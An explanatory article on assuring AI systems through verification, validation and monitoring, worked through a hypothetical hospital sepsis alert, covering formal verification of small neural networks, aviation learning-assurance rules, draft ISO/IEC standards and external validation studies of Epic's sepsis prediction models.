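# Verification, validation and monitoring of AI systems against standards for safety, transparency, comprehensibility and accountability

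## What assurance of an AI system consists of

Assurance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using evidence and argument to give people grounds to trust a claim about that system. These people are usually outside the project, such as a hospital about to buy a program, a regulator or a patient. They mostly cannot inspect the system, so they depend on what somebody else can show them. Engineers assured aircraft, medical devices and ordinary software long before anyone assured AI systems, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

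Assurance of an AI system consists mainly of verification, validation and monitoring. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use, which covers the purpose, users and setting for which it is supplied. Monitoring means measuring it repeatedly or continuously after it has entered use. All three are harder for a learning system, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

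### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it more successfully when they catch it early. Suppose a company trains a program on the records of patients from several hospitals, some of whom developed sepsis, and sells the program to another hospital. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the company is the provider (the party that supplies a system under its own name) and the hospital is the deployer (the party that uses it under its own authority).

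A hypothetical hospital program estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next few hours. Every 15 minutes it takes in the patient's age, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate, blood pressure and latest blood results, and returns a risk estimate between 0 and 1. If the estimate passes a threshold, the nurse on the ward gets an alert and decides whether to call a doctor to the bed. The doctor then decides whether to take blood for culture and start antibiotics. The program makes neither decision, but it affects which patients the staff look at first. All figures given for this example are also hypothetical.

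### Claim, standard and evidence

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary for this field, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, people can assure only a claim about a system, not the system in general, so the wording of the claim matters a great deal.

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value, for a given period and under given conditions. "The sepsis alert is safe" does not meet this definition, because it leaves open what would make it false. The provider might say instead that, on the hospital's adult wards during the first year of use, the alert flags at least 80% of the patients who develop sepsis, at least three hours before onset, with no more than a 5% chance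 that the true share is lower. A critic then knows what evidence would refute the claim, and the hospital knows that it does not cover use in the children's ward.

The 80% threshold also needs justification, because a claim can be true and still set too low a threshold to be useful. A standard defines what counts as good enough, and often how to measure it, for a whole class of systems, whereas a specification applies to one system. In the EU, some standards, known as harmonised standards, also have legal effect.

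Evidence is the data to which the argument for a claim refers. ISO/IEC/IEEE give the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits as examples. Data do not support a claim without an argument to connect the two. If the provider tested the alert on records from three other hospitals, somebody has to argue that the patients there resemble the patients here, and a sceptical buyer should probably push hardest at exactly that step. (Engineers call the structured version of such an argument, with the evidence attached to each part, an assurance case.)

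Assurance does not have to be done by an outsider. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes it as a way to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and includes AI developers among those who can carry it out. A provider's own test report is therefore evidence, though how far it should be believed is a separate question.

### Audits, certificates and benchmark scores

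People often use "assurance" to mean only one part of it, such as an audit. An audit is an examination of records, practices or a system against stated criteria, usually by someone who did not produce them. An auditor might check whether the sepsis alert misses more women than men, or whether the provider kept proper records of its training data. Either finding could support or undermine a claim, but the auditor has checked only what the criteria cover. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a "toolkit" for assurance in its online catalogue of AI policies. The toolkit includes bias audits, compliance audits, risk assessments, impact assessments and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). The advice there is to combine several of these over a system's life.

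A certificate records the verdict of a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The verdict normally applies to a particular version at a particular date. A buyer who sees only the certificate does not see the reasoning behind the verdict, but should at least find out which requirements the assessor used. A certificate for the provider's quality management, for instance, covers how the company runs itself, and a well-run company can still sell an alert that does not work on this hospital's patients.

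A benchmark score is a system's result on a fixed set of test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, is drafting guidance on how to produce such scores for language models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation and states that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Even a flawless benchmark may not show how well a system will work where it is used. The sepsis alert might score very well on a public archive of intensive-care records, where staff constantly take many kinds of measurements, and do much worse on an ordinary ward where a nurse takes a temperature twice a day.

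### Building the product right, building the right product

The usual definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2015 edition defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled", and validation as confirmation, also by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of its particular intended use. *Trev and Spike present the definitive guide to Verification and validation* (2016), a guide for makers of medical devices from the British standards body BSI, puts the two more plainly as "Did we make what we said we would make?" and "Does it do what it says on the tin?" The second question is a little misleading, since comparing a product with its label sounds more like verification.

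In 1984, the American software engineer Barry Boehm framed verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as the question "Are we building the right product?"

A system can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Suppose the specification for the sepsis alert requires a new score every 15 minutes and, in 80% of sepsis cases, a flag before the doctor enters the diagnosis in the record. The provider checks both requirements and the alert passes. On the ward, however, doctors tend to order antibiotics as soon as they suspect sepsis and enter the diagnosis hours later. Most of the flags therefore reach people who are already treating the patient, and the alert is of little use even though it meets its specification. Conversely, an alert that takes 20 minutes to refresh instead of the specified 15 fails verification, but it may still do everything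 the doctors need.

ISO/IEC/IEEE make nearly the same distinction as ISO 9000. Assurance can justify confidence that a system, as specified, meets real-world needs, that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification, or both. One small difference is that ISO 9000 applies validation to the finished product, not to the specification. This may hardly matter for ordinary software, but a learning system picks up a great deal in training that nobody specified. It can still behave unexpectedly even if its specification is sound and it has been faithfully checked against it, so it seems safer to validate the finished system.

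### NIST's outline

NIST's *Outline* (2025), published in July 2025, is a plan for a standard on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. It treats evaluation as the general activity, distinguishes verification from validation by their goals, and treats testing as one method among many. Other lists of these four terms tend to present them as consecutive steps.

| Term | Meaning in NIST's scheme | Example with the sepsis alert |
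|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining, by a documented method, how far something meets set criteria | The hospital compares three competing alerts before it buys one |
| Verification | Evaluation with the goal of checking a system against its specification | The provider confirms that scores refresh every 15 minutes and that the alert flags the agreed share of cases |
| Validation | Evaluation with the goal of checking a system against its intended use | The hospital runs the alert silently for two months and asks doctors whether its flags would have changed their decisions |
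| Testing | One method: measuring a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure | An engineer runs the alert on 5,000 stored records and counts the hits and misses |

Goal and method vary independently. The engineer's run on stored records could serve verification, or validation if the records came from the right wards. Interviews with doctors may be the best evidence on whether the alert helps, even though they are not testing in this sense.

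Validation, as NIST describes it, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the particular organisation. A model's developer understands the model but often has little idea how customers will use it, while the customer knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. The provider of the sepsis alert can therefore verify it more or less alone, but needs the hospital to validate it.

The definitions of these terms are not settled. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, uses the words differently, tying verification to the design of the model and validation to evaluating the model before deployment. In May 2026 ISO replaced the 2015 edition of ISO 9000 with *Quality management* (ISO, 2026), which modified some definitions. At the end of July 2026 NIST had still published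 only the outline of the planned standard, although the companion draft on documentation had come out. A week later NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft method for designing evaluations to suit a particular organisation. The first item on which the agency asked for comment was how to define these four terms.

### Where learning systems strain the scheme

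In conventional software, a wrong answer shows that the code contains a bug, which a programmer can look for. Levene and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts numbers into ascending order, where each input has only one correct result. In the sepsis alert, no line of code contains the rule for recognising sepsis. The provider's engineers chose a type of model and a set of records, and the rule is spread across the numerical values that training produced. The alert is expected to miss some patients. Levene and colleagues say that what counts is the proportion of correct decisions, not whether each one is correct.

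Verifying a requirement stated as a proportion takes a large enough sample. Suppose the specification demands that the alert flag at least 80% of sepsis cases, and in a test on 200 such patients it flags 164, or 82%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 87%, so the true rate could well be below 80%. With 2,000 patients and the same 82%, the interval narrows to roughly 80.3% to 83.7%, and the provider has a reasonable case that the alert meets the requirement. If 3 in every 100 patients develop sepsis, finding 2,000 of them means going through the records of about 67,000 admissions. NIST warns that evaluators of AI will often have to rely on such probabilistic findings, and that whoever receives the results needs to understand them as such.

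Some AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input. The sepsis alert as described, once trained, would give the same score to the same readings every time. That would change if the provider added a language model to summarise the nurses' notes, since such models commonly choose their words partly at random, and one summary might mention a suspected infection that the next left out. A single trial of each case would then prove little, so the tester would have to repeat it. Retraining has a similar effect over a longer period. Levene and colleagues point out that a model which adapts to new data may change its response to old inputs, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

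Changes in a system's surroundings can also make earlier evidence invalid. This problem is called drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The inputs drift if, for example, the hospital laboratory buys a new analyser that reads slightly higher than the old one. The relation between readings and outcomes can shift if the alert works, because nurses begin treatment sooner and patients with readings that used to lead to sepsis now recover without it. The provider's test results from before installation then no longer reflect conditions on the ward.

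NIST considers all evaluation results time-bound, especially those for AI, and notes that a plan may need to include continuous or regular re-evaluation. The older ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary allows for claims about a property that must hold continuously, but its scope excludes the assurance of a service in ongoing operation, such as a sepsis alert that a hospital has just switched on.

### Four questions about one alert

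Standards for AI systems deal with many properties. Four areas matter here, and each comes down to a different question about the sepsis alert.

Safety concerns whether the system harms anyone. A missed case can kill a patient. False alarms also cause harm, because patients receive antibiotics they don't need and nurses learn to ignore the alert.

Transparency means that relevant information about a system is available to those entitled to it, so assessing it involves checking what the provider and the hospital disclose, and to whom. The hospital may want to know which patients the training records came from, while a patient may only want to know whether a program had a part in the decision.

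Comprehensibility is the degree to which a given person can understand and predict a system's behaviour, so it depends on who that person is. The provider could be very transparent and publish every numerical value in the model, but the night nurse would still not know why the patient in bed 12 has a score of 0.7. A statistician might understand more from the same material.

Accountability for an AI system is the duty of an identified party to explain and justify its conduct to another party that can impose consequences. If the sepsis alert does not go off and a patient dies, the provider may blame the threshold that the hospital chose, and the hospital may blame the model. Levene and colleagues class accountability as a social principle rather than a technical one such as robustness, and they expect metrics to capture the technical and partly technical principles. An evaluator could run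 the alert on a million records without learning who has to explain the death to the family. To learn that, the evaluator would have to read the contract between the provider and the hospital, and find out who set the threshold and who had the authority to change it.

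## Verification against a written specification

Verification can check only the requirements that the specification states. The provider of the sepsis alert can specify that every score must lie between 0 and 1, but cannot write a rule that identifies, from heart rates and blood results, a patient who is about to develop sepsis. The provider uses the patient records in place of such a rule.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that aviation standards assume every behaviour begins as a written requirement, which an engineer can trace to particular lines of code and then test. A learned model's intended behaviour comes from data instead, and nobody can trace a requirement to the model's weights, the numerical values that training sets, because people can't interpret them. The usual measure of thorough testing also fails.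 Programmers measure how much of the code their tests have run, since a line that never ran might hide a bug. But almost every neuron in a neural network takes part in every calculation, so a test on a single input can reach 100% coverage without showing how the model will handle the next one.

### Exact requirements and learned ones

Many requirements for the alert can still be exact. The score must lie between 0 and 1, and engineers usually guarantee this by making the last step of the network convert any number into one in that range. A new score might also have to appear within two seconds of the readings. A network of fixed size does much the same arithmetic for every patient, so an engineer can work out the longest time it will need on a given machine.

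A requirement for stability under small changes needs more careful wording. No useful alert can meet a specification that small changes in the readings must never switch it on or off. As the readings move from those of a healthy patient to those of a very sick one, the alert has to come on at some point, and a small change can switch it on for a patient just short of that point. The provider could instead limit how far the score may move (for example, by no more than 0.05 if the thermometer is off by 0.1 °C), or name particular patients for whom the alert must hold steady.

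The specification could also require that if blood lactate rises and all other inputs stay the same, the score never falls, since high lactate is a common warning sign in sepsis. This requirement is exact too, but checking it means comparing two runs of the model.

"Recognise sepsis" has no such form. The closest the provider can get is a proportion, such as flagging 80% of cases, and then the records determine what counts as a case. A doctor who enters a diagnosis late, or a clerk who picks the wrong code, has changed the specification without knowing it. Verifying this requirement therefore involves checking the data as well as the model, and what remains is the sampling problem from the previous section. (How low a failure rate has to be is a matter for safety standards.)

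### Proving a property of a small network

For exact requirements, formal verification can do something that testing can't, which is to cover infinitely many inputs at once. A network with two inputs is enough to show how:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x1 be a patient's breathing rate and x2 the blood pressure, both rescaled, and let the alert sound when y > 0. A patient with x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.2 gets y = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the alert sounds. The specification requires it to sound even if each reading is off by up to 0.1. A tester could try a thousand combinations within those limits and still miss the one that fails.

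Interval arithmetic handles all the possible values together by replacing each number with a range and working out the lowest and highest result that each step could give.

| Quantity | Readings off by up to 0.1 | Readings off by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
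| h2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y by interval arithmetic | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| True range of y | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

With errors of up to 0.1, the method proves the property by showing that y is at least 0.2. With errors of up to 0.2, it fails to prove the property, although y never drops below 0.2. It calculates a lower bound of −0.2 by subtracting the highest h2 from the lowest h1, but the lowest h1 needs x1 = 0.8 and the highest h2 needs x1 = 1.2, and no patient has both breathing rates at once.

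ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on verifying and validating AI systems, defines a method as sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if the method reports every property that holds. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, so failing to verify a property with it doesn't show that the network lacks that property.

A better bound keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. Over the wider range, x1 + x2 − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, where ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its two end points. This gives h2 ≤ 0.75 × (x1 + x2 − 0.8). Since h1 = x1 − x2 throughout the range, y is at least 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2 + 0.6. The lowest value of this expression is 0.1, at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4. This is still below the true minimum, but the proof only needs a positive bound.

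Where even such bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. In the example, only the sign of x1 + x2 − 1 is in doubt. If it is positive, then h2 = x1 + x2 − 1, the x1 terms cancel, and y = 1 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. If it is zero or negative, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at least 0.4. The alert sounds in both cases. The verifier can also split the inputs, but this is slower. If it cuts the range of x1 into strips of width w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 − w in each strip. With two strips the bound is exactly 0, which is just too low to prove that the alert sounds, but with four it is 0.1, which is enough.

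An exact solver instead searches for a violation, meaning values that satisfy the input limits, the network's equations and the negation of the requirement, y ≤ 0. If x1 + x2 − 1 is positive, a violation requires x2 ≥ 0.5. Otherwise, it requires x1 ≤ x2. The input limits exclude both, so the property holds. If the specification had allowed x2 to reach 0.5, the solver could have returned x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where y = 0, as a counterexample.

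### From collision avoidance to image recognition

One undecided neuron makes two cases, and 30 can make more than a billion. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a solver that delays these splits for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a network of ReLUs is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a fast method for deciding in every case whether a counterexample exists would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in the large class known as NP, and nobody has found such a method or shown that none exists. NP-completeness does not mean that the time has to grow exponentially, and in practice good bounds let a tool dismiss many cases at once.

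Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, which *MLEAP*, a 2024 report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues for Europe's aviation regulator, describes as an air-to-air collision avoidance system for drones. Such networks can replace the lookup tables that hold the system's advice for a grid of situations, which saves memory. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. One requirement was that the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some of the requirements, found violations of others and ran out of time on a few. ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because the tables already contain the right answer for every situation they list, and no such table exists for sepsis.

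The same 45 networks are still used in the field's annual competition, where tools now get six hours for all 186 questions about them, or just under two minutes each on average. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like the one above with branch-and-bound and comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

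An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (mostly weights). The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, or roughly ten thousand times as many. The organisers chose to include a network of that size, which doesn't show that tools can reliably handle it. The tools had six hours for 18 questions about that network and could time out on any of them. The parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty. One image generator in the competition has up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary, compared with about 150,000 for the image classifier.

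These tools should easily handle the sepsis alert, which has perhaps a dozen inputs, but not a language model that reads the nurses' notes. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, and it is hard even to define a small change to a sentence. The competition includes a sentence classifier, but it has only about 4,000 parameters and takes in 30 numbers that represent the sentence.

A buyer should look closely at any report that a tool has "verified" a network. The competition organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable check on a claimed proof. They mostly learn that a proof is wrong when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A positive result also means different things for different tools. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches a large sample of inputs and can report that a property holds without having proved it. NNV, which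 came fifth, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they required a counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly and stopped counting near misses in the output against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. The provider of the alert could allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property, such as y > 0.01.

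Engineers can check a growing range of properties with these tools. The version of the competition's file format released in 2026 can express requirements that compare several runs of one network, such as the rule about lactate, which the old format could not. One of the new benchmarks tests whether the ACAS Xu networks behave monotonically.

### Proving the code around the model

Most of a sepsis alert is ordinary software. It fetches readings from the hospital's records, converts units, fills in missing values, compares the network's score with the threshold and sends a message to the right ward. Even a perfect network would give unreliable scores if this code passed it temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Programmers can specify exactly what this code should do, and formal proof has a longer record of success with ordinary software than with neural networks.

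Proving that a system meets a written specification has often taken a lot of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. But once a proof is in a suitable formal language, a program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote it. People still have to read the property that was proved and decide whether it is the one they care about.

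A proof may cover only a narrow property. For example, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives. That assurance would be useful to a hospital whose software handles patient data. But a program without memory errors can still return the wrong answer, and no proof about the code surrounding a model can establish whether the model's weights pick out the right patients.

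### EASA's learning assurance

The most important requirement remains. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has the same difficulty with systems such as a camera that finds the runway, and it responds by assuring the learning process as well as the finished model. Engineers often draw the development of a conventional aircraft system as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes how they added a second V for data and training, making a W. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out the stages. The sepsis alert is outside EASA's remit but can illustrate them.

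The work starts with requirements for the learned component. Besides the usual requirements for safety, security and function, EASA asks for data quality requirements and an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For the alert, the domain might be adults on general wards with blood results less than a day old. Specialists then review the requirements for errors and gaps.

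In the next stage, data management, the developers collect, label and clean the records, and check that they cover the domain. To look for gaps, they can divide the domain into boxes and count the records in each. Five readings with ten bands each make 100,000 boxes. Many will be empty, and somebody has to decide which of the empty ones matter. Galibert and colleagues tried a range of methods for judging whether data are complete and representative. They found most of them promising, but none was enough alone or worked without expert analysis. The developers then split the records into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models (which isn't validation in the usual sense) and a test set, which they keep apart.

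Before training begins, in the stage that EASA calls learning process management, they fix the type of model, the training algorithm and the performance they expect. They also confirm that the model will not go on learning in use, which the 2024 guidance does not allow. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error rate on new cases may differ from the rate that the developers measured. One classic bound is:

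gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of model is. With d = 10,000, N = 67,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap between the error rates on training cases and new cases could be as large as 0.62, so a model that was wrong on 5% of its training patients might be wrong on about two-thirds of new ones. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 35 million training cases.

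EASA accepts that for large networks such bounds are often useless without an unreasonable amount of data. It points to other bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity and that developers can calculate from a separate test set. With 2,000 test patients, a standard bound of this sort gives a margin of about three percentage points. All these calculations assume that new patients resemble the ones in the data, an assumption to be checked during validation.

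The developers now train the model, compare versions on the validation set and repeat until they are satisfied. In learning process verification, they then measure the chosen model on the test set. If the result sends them back to change the data or the settings, they may have to gather a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. They also test the model on noisy readings, cases at the edge of the domain and beyond it, and inputs built to mislead it. EASA considers formal methods promising for this stage but, given the state of research in 2024, limited to local evaluations. The proof about one patient and a small range of measurement error is one such evaluation.

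The developers then move the model from their own machines to the equipment that will run it. This step, model implementation, may involve a new file format or lower-precision arithmetic, either of which could change the outputs slightly. The developers therefore verify the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model, by comparing it with the original, repeating the measurements on the test set, and testing it again on the target hardware with the real sensors connected. For the alert, this last test would use the hospital's own server and a live feed from the wards.

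In the next stage, which EASA calls "verification of verification", the applicant confirms that the test data covered the whole domain and that the evaluation included every pair of the domain's parameters, such as age with temperature, and explains any discrepancies. Finally, the engineers use conventional methods to verify the component's requirements in the complete system.

### How far the aviation rules have got

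A careful development process makes errors less likely, but it is indirect evidence about the resulting model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has this concern about ED-324/ARP6983, a draft industry standard from the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE that uses a similar W-shaped process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA would prefer evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

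The FAA has agreed on such evidence for at least one product, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network comes from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, and the company deliberately chose an advisory function with a low safety impact. The FAA's point seems right but incomplete, because measurements of the finished model are only as good as the test data. An assessor would also want the kind of evidence that EASA's data management stage produces, in order to judge those data.

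EUROCAE and SAE have limited the first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 to levels C and D, the less critical of the four assurance levels that aviation uses for safety-related components. Their working group has not yet agreed on levels A and B, and EASA will not accept applications at those levels at first either. The group had planned to release the standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

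EASA's own rules are also not yet final. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

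Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper in June 2026, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI that works with explicit symbols and rules, and operations with no human present.

### The draft ISO/IEC 42119-3

Outside aviation, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 42119-3, the verification and validation part of an international series on testing AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) put a final draft to the vote in July 2025 and sent it back to the committee that October. The second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026. It does not appear to have been published since. The online shop of the American standards institute ANSI lists a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*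 (2026), as the most recent version. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), gives an overview of testing and was published in November 2025.

The July 2025 ISO/IEC draft covers three approaches that complement testing: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The formal methods include interval-style bounds, exact solvers and model checking, which searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule. The draft also describes how to verify a large network by checking a smaller, simplified version. If the simplified network passes, so does the original. If it fails, the engineer checks whether the counterexample also makes the original fail, and refines the simplified version if it doesn't.

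Simulation is mainly for machines such as self-driving cars, where testing a dangerous situation on a real road could injure someone. Evaluation includes checking calibration, for example whether about 70% of patients with a sepsis score of 0.7 go on to develop sepsis.

The draft offers guidance and does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems, so a provider that followed it would still have to choose its own properties and thresholds. When a solver can neither prove nor refute a property, ISO/IEC suggest strengthening the conditions on the inputs, the outputs or both, and trying again. This advice needs care because stronger conditions on the inputs cover fewer cases. A provider that tried to prove the alert stable for temperature errors of up to 0.2 °C, but succeeded only for errors of up to 0.1 °C, should report the narrower claim.

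## Validation for the intended use

Verification alone can lead a hospital to buy the wrong sepsis alert. Suppose the specification requires an alert to flag 80% of cases. One product fails because it flags only 70%, while a rival passes by flagging 85%, but flags them after doctors have noticed them. The first product could still do more good if the cases it misses are mostly patients in obvious trouble and most of its flags concern patients nobody was worried about.

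A good score on the developers' validation set doesn't validate a sepsis alert. Developers use that set to choose between versions of the model, and the highest score tends to overstate how well that version will perform. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which would catch 80% of sepsis cases in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 cases. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best scorer will typically catch about 85% by chance, but it will still catch only 80% in the long run on new patients.

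A separate test set removes this bias. But it usually comes from the same hospitals as the training records, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the system will perform at any other hospital. Medical researchers call a test on patients from elsewhere "external validation", and it is much closer to validation in the sense of ISO 9000.

### What the hospital has to assume

A test shows how one version of the alert scored on one set of records. The hospital wants to know whether the alert will help its own patients, and to get there from the test result somebody has to assume five things:

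1. The patients in the test resemble the hospital's patients.
2. The score measures something that matters to those patients.
3. Nurses and doctors will use the alerts in the way the provider expects.
4. The alert behaves on the ward as it did in the test.
5. Nothing relevant changes afterwards.

If any of these is false, the alert can fail even if the test result is correct. Testing on more records from the same source doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the score more precise.

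### The first Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a sepsis alert much like the hypothetical one, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

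Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated the model mainly by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports how the model's alerts performed at a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had promptly treated most of the sepsis patients it flagged. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients, 7% of the total, who had not received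 antibiotics in time.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute, IHPI, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had not miscalculated. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that learns from such records learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and ignored any score from after a clinician had intervened. The model may well have met its specification, but the specification was wrong because it targeted doctors' recognition of sepsis rather than sepsis itself.

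The model's performance depended on the patients as well as the definition. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies of the same model reported AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies of several Epic prediction tools and found that they performed worse, and much less consistently, than in the company's own figures.

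### The second version

Epic released a revised sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals can tune it on their own past patients and that it is trained on cases that meet Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

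*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting immediately after each had switched it on. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were about right. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the alert caught 60% of cases.

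| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score before onset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of the other cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
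| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital can't adopt another hospital's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the sites differ partly because sepsis that starts before a patient arrives is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay.

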